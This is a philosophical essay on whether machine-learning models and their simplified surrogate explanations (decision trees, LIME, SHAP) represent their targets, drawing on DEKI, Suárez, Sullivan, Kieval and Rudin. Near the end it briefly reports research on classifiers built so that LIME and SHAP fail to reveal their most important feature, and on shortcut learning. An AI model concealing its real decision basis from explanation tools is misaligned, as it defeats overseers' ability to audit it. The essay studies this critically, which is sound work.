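In mathematics, a structure is a set of objects together with relations among them. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners in the other. For example, the shipbuilder can pair each point on the model's hull with a point on the liner's. If the model is perfectly to scale, one distance on the model is twice another exactly when the matching distance on the liner is twice the other. Whatever she works out about the model's proportions is then true of the liner's.

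Isomorphism alone cannot determine what a model represents, because different things can share a structure. A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain electric circuit, so an equation's structure does not determine which of them it represents. Bas van Fraassen, a leading defender of the structural approach, accepts that one thing represents another only if someone uses it to do so. He also weakens the isomorphism requirement, so that the target's structure need only match part of the model's.

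Another difficulty is that isomorphism holds between mathematical structures, and a ship is not one. Patrick Suppes suggested that scientists compare their models with models of data, such as a smooth curve drawn through readings. But then the model seems to represent the data rather than the phenomenon, and Bogen and Woodward's example of the melting point of lead shows how different those are. Van Fraassen replies that for someone using a model there is no practical difference between representing the phenomenon and representing the data drawn from it.

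### Denotation and keys

R. I. G. Hughes describes modelling as denotation, demonstration and interpretation. The shipbuilder lets the model stand for the liner (denotation), tows it to find its resistance (demonstration), and turns the result into a claim about the liner (interpretation). Hughes does not offer these as necessary and sufficient conditions for representation, and says little about how interpretation works.

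Frigg and Nguyen try to fill that gap. Their account is called DEKI, after denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. A model M represents a target T as being a certain way if and only if:

1. M denotes T.
2. M exemplifies certain properties, which means that it has them and also refers to them. A paint sample exemplifies its colour, but not its rectangular shape.
3. M comes with a key that pairs these properties with other properties, or with themselves.
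4. M imputes at least one of the paired properties to T, which means that it ascribes the property to T.

The properties in the second condition may depend on how people interpret the object. Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks to model an economy. A litre of water in the machine counted as a certain amount of money, so a flow of water counted as a flow of money.

For the model ship, the key comes from fluid mechanics. Suppose the model is 1/25 as long as the liner. The shipbuilder tows it at 1/5 of the liner's speed (the square root of 1/25) so that its waves have the same shape as the liner's, only smaller. The liner's wave resistance is then about 25³, or 15,625, times the model's. If waves hold the model back with a force of 40 newtons, the key gives 625,000 newtons for the liner. Friction follows a different rule, so she has to calculate it separately.

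### True conclusions without resemblance

A key can make a model informative even when the model looks nothing like its target. James Nguyen compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with one whose colours are inverted. A digital photograph typically stores the red, green and blue at each point as numbers from 0 to 255, and inversion replaces each number v with 255 − v. The inverted photograph looks less like Obama, but a viewer who knows the rule can draw the same conclusions from it about his appearance.

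Nguyen applies the same idea to a model of racial segregation. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a board with counters of two colours, where a counter moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even when the rule requires only a third of a counter's neighbours to match it, the board usually ends up divided into large single-colour blocks. The board differs from any real city in that moving costs nothing, nobody discriminates against anyone, and a single rule determines every move.

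Nguyen's key translates what happens on the board into a weaker claim about cities. An outcome that is bound to happen in the model becomes one to which a city is susceptible, and the exact rule for moving becomes a weak preference. The resulting claim is that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have a weak preference about the race of their neighbours. This could be true even though cities do not resemble the board. The model does not support the much stronger claim that such preferences segregated Chicago.

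Representation would be too easy if any key were allowed. Suppose a salt shaker stands for Madagascar and the pepper mill beside it for Mozambique. A key that turns "to the right of" into "to the east of" then gives a true conclusion about geography, but only someone who already knew the geography could tell that this was the right key. In contrast, fluid mechanics supports the shipbuilder's key independently of the liner she is studying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Jared Millson and Mark Risjord that DEKI cannot distinguish justified conclusions from unjustified ones. DEKI's four conditions do not require evidence for the key, so this evidence has to come from elsewhere.

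### Deflationary accounts

Some philosophers doubt that any relation, whether similarity, isomorphism or a key, explains representation in general. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), gives only two necessary conditions for A to represent B:

1. The representational force of A points towards B. In other words, A leads competent and informed users to think of B.
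2. A allows such users to draw specific inferences about B, meaning inferences that they could not equally have drawn from any other object.

The model ship meets both conditions. The shipbuilder's use of it directs attention to the liner, and an engineer who knows the scaling rule can use the model to infer the liner's resistance. The salt shaker meets the first condition but not the second.

Valid reasoning from a representation can still lead to a false conclusion. Suárez, who is not British, imagines a photograph of himself waving the Union Jack at a royal parade. A sensible viewer might infer from it that he is British. His definitions of true and complete representation do not require resemblance to the target. A representation is true if it licenses no inferences to false conclusions about its target, and complete if it also licenses inferences to every truth about the target.

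Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, go further and try to do without representational force or denotation. On their account, M is a scientific representation of T if and only if scientists can draw justified conclusions from M that answer questions about T. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, sets out the five things that such a justification needs. For the model ship they would be roughly as follows:

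- Derivation: the figure for resistance follows from the experiment in the tank.
- Characterisation: the shipbuilder has interpreted the parts of the model in a way that suits what she knows about the liner.
- Measurement: measurements of the liner supplied the model's dimensions.
- Relevance: the result helps to answer her question about the engine.
- No defeaters: nothing undermines the inference, such as a tank so narrow that its walls disturb the waves.

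Critics suspect that accounts meant to do without denotation still rely on it. It is hard to say that a conclusion answers a question about the liner, or that part of the model stands for the bow, without assuming that the model already refers to the liner. Sartori (2026), in *Smugglers of reference*, argues that Khalifa, Millson and Risjord cannot avoid relying on denotation.

### Three items in a row

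The agronomist's tree g represents her network h. It is disputed whether neural networks represent phenomena at all, but suppose that the network also represents the phenomenon f, which is how wheat yield depends on weather and soil. Does the tree then represent the phenomenon?

Suárez argues that if A represents B and B represents C, A does not necessarily represent C. An engineer's graph of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge, and the bridge is an emblem of Edinburgh, but the graph does not represent Edinburgh. Poznic discusses another of Suárez's examples, Francis Bacon's variation on Diego Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X. According to Suárez, Bacon's painting represents the portrait and not the Pope.

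The bridge example is weak evidence about the tree, because an emblem and an engineering graph represent in very different ways. An emblem gives little information about a city, so someone using the graph can learn little about the city from it. In other chains, the first item does seem to represent the last. A photocopy of a map reproduces the map, and a walker can use it to find her way across the hills. Suárez's examples show only that the first item in a chain need not represent the last.

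If one thing denotes a second and the second denotes a third, it does not follow that the first denotes the third. The expression "the first word of the national anthem" denotes a word, and that word may denote a king, but the expression does not denote the king. On any account that requires denotation, including DEKI, the tree represents wheat yield only if someone uses it to stand for wheat yield.

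**Similarity** can weaken from one representation to the next. Suppose the tree, the network and the phenomenon have four features each, all of equal weight. The tree shares three features with the network, and the network shares three with the phenomenon, so by the simplified formula both similarities are 3/5, or 0.6. But the tree may share only two features with the phenomenon, giving a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33. If 0.5 counts as similar enough, the tree is similar enough to the network, and the network to the phenomenon, but the tree is not similar enough to the phenomenon. The same can happen with correlations. If the tree's correlation with the network and the network's with the phenomenon are both 0.8, the tree's correlation with the phenomenon can be as low as 0.28.

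The respects in which things are similar can also change from one step to the next. The tree might resemble the network in relying mainly on rainfall, while the network resembles the phenomenon only in its outputs. Then even perfect similarity at each step gives no reason to think that wheat depends mainly on rainfall.

**Isomorphism**, unlike similarity above a threshold, is transitive. If a formula ranks all fields exactly as the network does, and the network ranks them exactly as the harvest does, then so does the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as another sign that isomorphism is not representation. Isomorphism is also of limited use for surrogates, which are simpler than their models by design. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a surrogate and its model may be different types of algorithm and may use different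 features. As Poznic observes, a series of isomorphisms between models never reaches a physical target, so the last step must be a different kind of relation.

Keys can sometimes be combined. Suppose someone draws the model ship at a tenth of its size. A line 4 cm long on the drawing corresponds to 40 cm on the model, which corresponds to 10 m on the liner. Together, the two keys make the drawing a plan of the liner at a scale of 1 to 250. But the drawing has no resistance to measure, so someone who has only the drawing cannot use the rule for converting the model's resistance into the liner's.

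If $K_{gh}$ is the key from the tree to the network and $K_{hf}$ is the key from the network to the phenomenon, the combined key is

$$K_{gf} = K_{hf} \circ K_{gh}$$

which means applying $K_{gh}$ first and then $K_{hf}$. This works only for properties that come out of $K_{gh}$ and that $K_{hf}$ can take in. The number 3 at the end of a branch becomes "the network predicts about 3 tonnes for these fields", which becomes "these fields yield about 3 tonnes". Both steps are approximate, and their errors can add up.

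At best, $K_{gh}$ turns the tree's split on rainfall into the claim that the network relies on rainfall. The network's test scores support a rule for turning its predictions into yields, but no rule for turning what it relies on into what wheat needs. Without such a rule, the agronomist cannot conclude from the tree that water limits wheat.

Deflationary accounts differ on what the tree represents. For Suárez, the tree's representational force points to the network because the agronomist uses the tree to represent the network, and it does not point to wheat merely because the network's force does. For Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, the tree represents wheat if scientists can draw justified conclusions about wheat from it, whatever its maker intended. The tree might still fail on measurement, because measured yields affected it only through the network's predictions. It is also easy to find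 a defeater for conclusions about wheat, since rainfall and nitrogen may be correlated in the agronomist's fields.

### Changing the surrogate's target

A scientist can also declare that the finished tree is now about wheat, without relying on the chain. Most of the accounts allow this, because they make a model's target depend partly on its use. Suárez mentions that a spiral staircase can represent a spring for one user and the structure of DNA for another. In the same way, the agronomist could use the tree to describe her network and later use it to advise a farmer.

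Whether a representation is accurate depends on its target. LIME's large weights on words from message headers accurately described the newsgroup classifier, but the same weights are wrong if read as a description of how writing about Christianity differs from writing about atheism. The tree's figure for the driest field was wrong about the network but is right if the target is harvest A.

What a model represents also affects which corrections make sense. When reliable harvest records disagree with the tree, the agronomist should adjust the tree's numbers if it represents wheat, but not if it represents the network. Cranmer and colleagues in effect changed the target of their dark-matter formula when they fitted its constants to the simulation data instead of the network. They could then judge the formula by its errors on that data, whether or not it still matched the network.

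Researchers who unknowingly shift from making claims about the model to making claims about the natural phenomenon may keep citing the surrogate's fidelity, which is evidence only for the claims about the model.

### "Model-model" or "model of a model"

The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls the relation between a black box h and its phenomenon a model-world link, and the relation between an explanation g and h a model-model link. For the second, Oh and Jin prefer the philosopher Will Fleisher's term, "model-of-model link". They argue that Sullivan's term implies that g and h are both candidates for representing the phenomenon, when g is a model of h.

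Páez similarly distinguishes surrogates from the toy models of science. A toy model of a city, such as Schelling's board, shares a target in the world with a detailed model of that city, whereas a surrogate's target is another model. Páez holds that the developer's intentions determine the surrogate's target. Kieval thinks post-hoc methods explain mainly what a model does, and don't necessarily give scientists a usable representation of the phenomenon.

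The tree, as the agronomist built it, is better called a "model of a model", because she fitted it to the network's predictions and would count any departure from them as an error. But if use determines a model's target, she can later use the tree as a model of wheat, whatever it is called. Oh and Jin's denial that g is a candidate representation of f is therefore too strong if it covers every use of g. Their main argument does not depend on that denial, because it concerns what could justify a claim about the phenomenon's structure. The agronomist can change the tree's target without taking new measurements, so the change gives her no new reason to believe what the tree implies about wheat.

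## Whether a learned function represents its phenomenon

The inference from the tree to the network and then to wheat was based on the assumption that the network represents how yield depends on weather and soil. Some philosophers deny that it does. If they are right, even a surrogate that described the network perfectly would describe only a device for producing numbers, and the agronomist would need some other reason to connect the surrogate with wheat.

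### The sceptical argument

The argument has two premises:

1. People can learn about a phenomenon by reasoning about a model only if parts of the model stand for parts of the phenomenon.
2. The weights and hidden units of a trained network do not stand for parts of the phenomenon.

A network may predict a phenomenon very well, but it does not represent the phenomenon the way a scientific model should. Kieval traces this view to Boge, who holds that people give meaning to a network's inputs and outputs, while the numbers in between are only settings that the training algorithm adjusts.

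A linear formula is different. In

$$\text{yield} = 1 + 0.008 \times \text{rainfall} + 0.01 \times \text{nitrogen}$$

the 0.008 means that each extra millimetre of rain goes with 8 kg more wheat per hectare, if nitrogen stays the same. Now take a hidden unit that multiplies rainfall r by a weight a, replaces any negative result with zero, and passes the result on with a weight b. Its contribution to the prediction is b·max(0, ar). Doubling a and halving b changes no prediction, so the value of a cannot by itself measure anything about wheat.

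The product ab stays the same, however, so a larger part of a network might represent something even though no single weight does. In one such case, Cranmer and colleagues limited the messages in their graph network to two or three numbers, and the messages matched the true forces between particles almost perfectly. The second premise is therefore false of some networks, and whether it is true of a particular network is an empirical question.

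### Duede's two senses of "representation"

Engineers routinely call the activity inside a network a "representation", and Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, blames this habit for much of the confusion. In the functional sense, an internal state is a representation if it helps produce the system's behaviour. Neuroscientists use the word this way for patterns of neural firing, and any working network has many such states. In the relational sense, which philosophers of science use, a representation stands for a target by resembling it, corresponding to it or denoting it. A state can help produce a network's output without standing for anything in the phenomenon being modelled.

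Duede argues that networks represent their targets in the relational sense, because their inputs and outputs denote measured quantities. How finely they represent them remains an open question. In a fine-grained model, such as a linear regression, nearly every part means something about the target. The lattice gas is an example of a highly idealised model. Physicists have used it to simulate fluids on a grid where time advances in fixed steps, and it can reproduce the large-scale flow correctly even though real water has no such grid. Duede classes networks as highly idealised because there is no good general reason to think that their hidden parts stand for anything in the target.

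One of the paper's examples is a network that predicts the energy change when a compound forms, given only the elements in it. Its developers found that activity in the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while activity in later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes rather than proves that the layers hold chemical concepts and combine them into more abstract ones. The mathematics guarantees only that each layer transforms the output of the one before. Retraining the network can also change what every unit responds to, so it is hard to assign any single unit a fixed meaning.

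This is an argument that reasons are missing, and somebody may find some for a particular network. The grouping by periodic table is a modest reason. The developers had not given the network the elements' groups, so the activity in the first layer does carry information about chemical groups. Showing that the network uses this information would take further experiments, such as altering that activity and observing the predictions.

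### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, rather than the usual explanation of opacity, stops scientists from using a network to understand a phenomenon. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

The argument starts with Schelling's board of coloured counters, which gives a how-possibly explanation of racial segregation by showing that mild preferences about neighbours would be enough to produce it. To give a how-actually explanation, an account of how segregation did come about, someone has to show that such preferences influence where people live. Studies from the early 1990s found limited evidence that they do. That evidence improved the explanation, but tracking each counter's moves or learning which programming language ran the simulation would not have.

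Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records, after training on more than 700,000 patients. It shows how a single model can predict many diseases from past records, but not why anyone falls ill. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop the disease. If so, the model partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests.

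A network that recognises melanoma from photographs has much lower link uncertainty. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so doctors can use the network to help explain why a certain mole needs a biopsy. (Its training images showed mainly white skin, so the explanation does not extend to everyone.)

Link uncertainty is greatest for a network that guesses sexual orientation from faces. Given five dating-site photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83%. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also relied on grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which prenatal hormones do not explain. Other research also counts against the theory.

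The three networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why one of them helps scientists understand its subject more than another. But this does not show that opacity is harmless, which would require comparing a readable model with an opaque one when the outside evidence is equally good for both.

Opacity can also make the evidence harder to collect. Schelling's rule makes it clear that researchers should investigate people's preferences about their neighbours, but with Deep Patient they first have to find out what the predictions depend on. Sullivan partly agrees, accepting that a system known only by its inputs and outputs would explain very little and that scientists need tools such as saliency maps to catch a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. These maps mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. A surrogate can similarly suggest which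 claims about the phenomenon to test.

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, find the term "link uncertainty" ambiguous because a link can fail in two ways. Roughly, it fails empirically when scientists lack evidence for what the model implies about the world, and representationally when the model does not represent the relevant part of the world. They still hold that direct analysis of a network's hidden layers can improve understanding of the phenomenon. Sullivan disputes their distinction in a reply.

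### Learned models as toy models

Sullivan has also answered the sceptics' first premise. According to Kieval, Sullivan argues that networks represent their targets with the help of a suitable key, much as highly idealised toy models such as Schelling's board do.

The melanoma network's developers, for example, shrank every photograph to a standard size before training. A shrunken image is less like the mole, but someone who knows it was shrunk can still use it to draw conclusions about the mole.

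Interpreting what the network has learned takes two steps, because the reader learns about the network through an explanation method. The first step might turn millions of weights into the statement that the network relied on uneven pigment. The second turns this statement into a more cautious claim about skin, that uneven pigment may be a sign of melanoma. These steps correspond to the keys $K_{gh}$, from the tree to the network, and $K_{hf}$, from the network to wheat. Sullivan grants that perhaps nobody knows the right key, and that the explanation method adds its own idealisations. For readers who do not accept that a key is enough for representation, Sullivan suggests asking instead whether the network's idealisations distort anything that matters. For example, shrinking the photographs is harmless unless the diagnosis depends on details that shrinking removes.

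The comparison with toy models is weakest on the origin of the second key. Schelling wrote the rule for moving counters to represent a preference, so much of the key was already set when he designed the model, whereas nobody designed any part of the melanoma network to represent pigment.

### Kieval's objection and theory-based architectures

Kieval develops this difficulty into an objection about scientific practice. A generic network is one whose design would work equally well for wheat, speech or share prices. Its users enter the inputs, read the prediction and accept it. Unlike the shipbuilder with her model, they do not divide the network into parts, decide what each stands for and reason from there.

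A generic network therefore represents nothing on accounts of representation that depend on such interpretation, including DEKI. It also fails on Khalifa, Millson and Risjord's account, which requires justified inference. The choice of data can supply the measurement that such inference needs, and the idealisations in the design can supply relevance, but nothing supplies characterisation, the interpretation of the model's parts. One could follow Suárez and count any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another as representation, but Kieval worries that this would make representation almost trivial.

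Kieval's doubt that post-hoc explanations can fill this gap seems too strong when the explanation is itself a usable model, such as Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter formula, which people can reason with directly. But in that case the formula represents the phenomenon, and the network only helped people find it.

Kieval's own proposal is that scientists can put their knowledge into a network's design, or architecture, instead of interpreting its parts afterwards. The example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The distances between any three amino acids i, j and k must satisfy the triangle inequality:

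$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

When a network's design fits what scientists already know about the target, they have some reason to believe that the trained network has learned real structure, even if nobody can read it, though later evidence could overturn that belief. In a protein, for example, if residue i is 5 ångströms from residue k, and k is 4 from residue j, then i and j are at most 9 apart. A generic network could estimate the three distances separately and put i and j 12 apart, which is geometrically impossible. AlphaFold2 has layers designed to push its estimates towards distances that fit together. Kieval calls this "indirect characterisation".

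The strength of this reason depends on the constraint. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, not just those in a protein. Building it into a model makes the output more likely to be a possible shape, but the inequality has nothing to do with why proteins fold as they do.

Cranmer and colleagues' experiments also show that an architecture suited to the phenomenon may not be enough. All four versions of their graph network shared the structure of Newtonian mechanics, but the standard version's messages had almost no linear relation to the true forces. The messages may still have encoded the forces in some complicated way, and Kieval does not claim that people will be able to read what a network has learned. But a scientist who wants to extract a law from the network has to be able to find it there.

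### The no-miracles argument

Good predictions may be evidence that a network accurately represents its target. Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, in a weaker version of its authors' earlier argument. Let S mean that a system predicts well and R that it accurately represents its target. The earlier argument assumes that P(S | R) is high and P(S | not R) is low, and concludes that P(R | S) is high.

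We cannot infer that a network probably represents its target from the fact that it predicts well without some idea of how common such networks are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 networks represent their targets, and that 90% of those 20 predict well, as do 5% of the other 980. Then 67 networks predict well, but only 18 of them, about 27%, represent their targets.

The earlier argument deals with this by taking into account how often systems of the same kind succeed. The success rate determines the missing figure:

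$$P(R) = \frac{P(S) - P(S \mid \text{not } R)}{P(S \mid R) - P(S \mid \text{not } R)}$$

In the example, 6.7% of the networks succeed, and from that rate we can calculate that 2% represent their targets. If 47.5% succeeded, P(R) would be 50%, and about 95% of the successful networks would represent their targets. In practice the success rate is hard to measure, because researchers seldom publish their failures. Those who proposed the argument did not claim that it was sound, only that it was as good as the traditional argument for scientific theories, so anyone who rejects the traditional argument can reject this one too.

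The argument's weakest premise is that networks seldom predict well without representing their targets. Duede cites evidence that image classifiers trained on popular benchmarks rely overwhelmingly on shortcut learning, in which they use meaningless patterns that happen to match the right labels throughout the benchmark. If 40% of networks that don't represent their targets predict well anyway, and the overall success rate is still 47.5%, then P(R), the share of all networks that represent their targets, falls to 15%, and only 28% of the successful networks represent theirs.

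A defender can reply that success should mean success on new kinds of data, where shortcuts tend to fail. That would make the premise more plausible, but it leaves open what the target is. If the target of a transformer that predicts planets' orbits is each planet's path, representing it accurately is hardly different from predicting it accurately, and the conclusion adds nothing. If the target is the force of gravity, good predictions are weak evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks given more past positions predicted orbits better, but probes recovered the force from them less accurately.

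The newer version of the argument concludes only that successful systems contain "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were about something. In the agronomist's network, a quasi-representation might be a pattern of activity that rises and falls with soil moisture and affects the prediction, whether or not it is *about* soil moisture. *Explaining AI’s successes* uses the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as its example. This weaker conclusion avoids the dispute over whether a machine's internal states can be about anything, and even people who reject scientific realism can accept it. It does not help with shortcuts, though, because a network that predicts yield from the quirks of one region's records need not contain any pattern that follows soil moisture.

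### Disagreements about the word and about the evidence

Duede and Kieval's disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "represent", because given the same facts about a network, they would mostly draw the same conclusions about wheat. Both accept that a generic network's inputs and outputs have a meaning, and that nobody has established what its hidden parts stand for. Duede calls such a network a highly idealised representation, and Kieval is reluctant to call it a representation at all, but neither would let the agronomist infer from its weights how wheat uses water. It also makes no difference to her whether the network is called a "representation" or a "quasi-representation". The word "understanding" causes similar trouble. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* concludes that the value of neural networks for understanding the world depends partly on what people mean when they say that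 networks provide understanding, and partly on how people use them.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the words the same way. Someone who accepts the no-miracles argument should expect an accurate network to contain a pattern that tracks soil moisture, or something else that matters to wheat, while someone who gives more weight to shortcut learning should not. Kieval's claim that a theory-based design makes such a pattern more likely is also about more than words. Researchers could test both the expectation and Kieval's claim by training many equally accurate networks, some generic and some theory-based, on phenomena whose workings they already know, and counting how often the networks' internal states match those workings. Another substantive question is whether scientists can reduce link uncertainty without first finding out what a network relies on.

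All sides can agree that good test scores justify predictions for similar fields. Even if the no-miracles argument is sound, it shows only that the agronomist's network has captured something about wheat. She needs an explanation of the network to find out what it has captured, and the small tree she built for this purpose leaves out most of what the network computes.

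## Whether a simplified surrogate can explain the model

The agronomist's tree leaves out so much that it will misstate her network's output for some fields. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such errors make surrogates untrustworthy, and that people who make serious decisions should use readable models from the start. Several philosophers reply that science relies on useful falsehoods, and that a surrogate can be one of them.

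### Rudin's objection

Rudin objects that a surrogate that gives the same output as the model for every input makes the model unnecessary, while any other surrogate is wrong about the model somewhere. People build surrogates because they cannot interpret the model, so their surrogates normally differ from it. Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong".

Rudin allows one exception, when the black box computes a function simple enough to be interpretable. A network with thousands of weights might happen to predict 3 tonnes below 300 mm of rain and 6 tonnes above, and a decision tree with one question could then match it exactly.

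Rudin also argues that a surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong explanation a tenth of the time, and that someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the model either. This argument is less convincing. Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the model can check whether they agree on a given case, and tests against real outcomes can justify trust in a model that nobody has explained. However, more than a tenth of the explanations may be wrong, because a surrogate can reach the same output as the model for a different reason.

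Rudin considers this last fault the more important one. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

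An invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose a score ignores race and is 10 for defendants aged 20 and 4 for those aged 30 or 40. In the records, everyone from one racial group is 20 or 40, and everyone from the other group is 30. Then the formula

$$\text{score} = 13 - 0.3 \times \text{age} + 3 \times (\text{1 for the first group, 0 for the second})$$

matches every recorded score exactly. It needs the term for race only because a straight line cannot follow the uneven effect of age. Rudin would call such a formula a "summary of predictions" and not an explanation.

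### The rationalisation objection

Some critics think that surrogates rationalise a model's outputs, much as people sometimes make a decision for one reason and afterwards give another. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs but do not describe how it reasons. It adds that they have no formal connection to the original model, which is too strong for surrogates, because they are fitted to the model's outputs.

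This objection concerns how the surrogate works, whereas Rudin's dilemma concerns what it outputs. The two programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to n could replace each other, so the dilemma is no objection to using one as a surrogate for the other. But the formula would be a wrong explanation of how the step-by-step program gets its answer.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher combined the two complaints into one argument, roughly as follows:

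1. A surrogate works differently from the model it explains.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the model's.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably gives little understanding of the model.
4. Therefore, surrogates give little understanding of the models they explain.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because many respected scientific models also work differently from their targets and make some wrong predictions.

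### How a false gas law explains gases

The ideal gas law is

$$PV = nRT$$

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false. The van der Waals equation corrects for them with two constants, a and b, that differ from gas to gas:

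$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmospheres and the corrected equation gives 0.995. In one litre, they give 22.4 and 19.8 atmospheres. The ideal law's false assumptions cause little error when the gas is thin but considerable error when it is dense.

Philosophers disagree about why the simpler law is worth keeping. Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happens means knowing what made a difference to it, so a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference. Setting the attraction between molecules to zero shows that attraction makes no real difference in a thin gas, which is harder to see from the more accurate equation.

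Angela Potochnik also allows scientists to distort things that do make a difference, if this brings out a pattern that interests them. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists use a model to explain how this sharing could evolve. In the model, bats do better in the long run if they return favours, and the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sex both affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make the effect of returned favours harder to see.

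Catherine Elgin calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", which need only be true enough for the purpose at hand. But Páez cites Jonathan Kvanvig's view that idealised models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense". If Kvanvig is right, comparing surrogates with the gas law does little to show that surrogates provide understanding.

### Surrogates as idealised models of models

Fleisher argues that a surrogate is an idealised model whose target is another model. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and LIME explains the refusal with a linear formula simple enough to work out by hand. The formula gives most features a weight of zero, which marks them as unimportant, much as the ideal gas law marks attraction between molecules as unimportant. It describes only small changes to the application, so it misrepresents what large changes would do, but it directs attention to changes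 the applicant could make, such as earning slightly more.

A bad model can be simple too, so Fleisher treats these benefits only as signs of a good idealisation. The surrogate must also pass the tests that scientists apply to any model, such as making correct predictions. In a conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher adds that the right idealisation depends on the black box and the audience.

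The comparison with the gas law is doubtful for terms set to zero. Physicists set attraction to zero because they have good evidence that it is negligible in a thin gas. LIME sets a feature's weight to zero whenever including it would exceed the user's limit on the number of features, even if it matters almost as much as the ones LIME kept. If two features carry nearly the same information, LIME may keep one and drop the other. A zero may therefore reflect the user's limit more than how the network uses the feature.

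### Sullivan's SIDEs framework

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that being false is not in itself a fault, but wants a way to separate good idealisations from deceptive ones. One of Sullivan's examples of a bad idealisation comes from a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped the assumption.

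To see how the framework's four steps apply to LIME, suppose the bank's network refuses anyone who earns less than €20,000 or owes more than €10,000. The applicant earns €15,000 and owes €15,000. LIME, limited to one feature, selects her debt.

1. **Purpose.** Decide what the explanation is for. The applicant may want to understand the refusal, or she may want to know how to get the loan.
2. **Idealisation practice.** Choose a kind of idealisation that suits the purpose, and justify the choice. Sullivan tries Strevens's kind, because LIME also tries to pick out the few features that made the difference.
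3. **Ideals and rules.** Turn the aims of that practice into a test. The "map" rule requires the surrogate to match the model's output for every input. The "elimination" rule requires the model's decision to stay the same when someone removes any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. A weaker, probabilistic version of either rule requires it to hold only with some minimum probability.
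4. **User-facing explanation.** Present the result so that users know its purpose and its limits, and check with real users that they do.

The idealisation succeeds only if it passes every step and the steps fit together.

LIME's explanation, which names only the applicant's debt, passes the elimination rule here because the network still rejects her if the bank replaces her income with a typical one, say €40,000. But an explanation that named only her income would pass too, since the network would also reject her with a typical debt. The rule therefore does not pick out a single explanation. "Your debt was enough" is a true but incomplete account of why she was refused. It is misleading if she wants to know how to get the loan, because she could pay off the whole debt and the network would still reject her.

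The map rule requires perfect fidelity, so Rudin's dilemma applies to it, and a simple surrogate can pass only if the model was already simple. The elimination rule is closer to what Strevens meant, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested it. Such an experiment, like other tests that edit a model's inputs, could create cases that never occur.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations in Strevens's sense. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP did not reveal the most important feature.

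One remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Slack and colleagues' attacks on LIME did not work against SHAP, although their attacks on SHAP also affected LIME. This remedy would still require a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and several explanations at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks it may be useful only to engineers checking a model.

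### Páez's conditions on toy surrogate models

Páez doubts that the usual categories of idealisation fit simple surrogates. Scientists use Galilean idealisations to make a problem manageable until better methods let them restore the missing detail, but restoring all the detail to a surrogate would turn it into the model it was supposed to explain. Strevens's kind of idealisation has to identify the true difference-makers, but many equally accurate surrogates can use different features, and Páez thinks there is no ground truth for choosing between them.

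This last claim seems wrong, because researchers can find out what a network responds to by editing its inputs, even if several trees match its outputs equally well.

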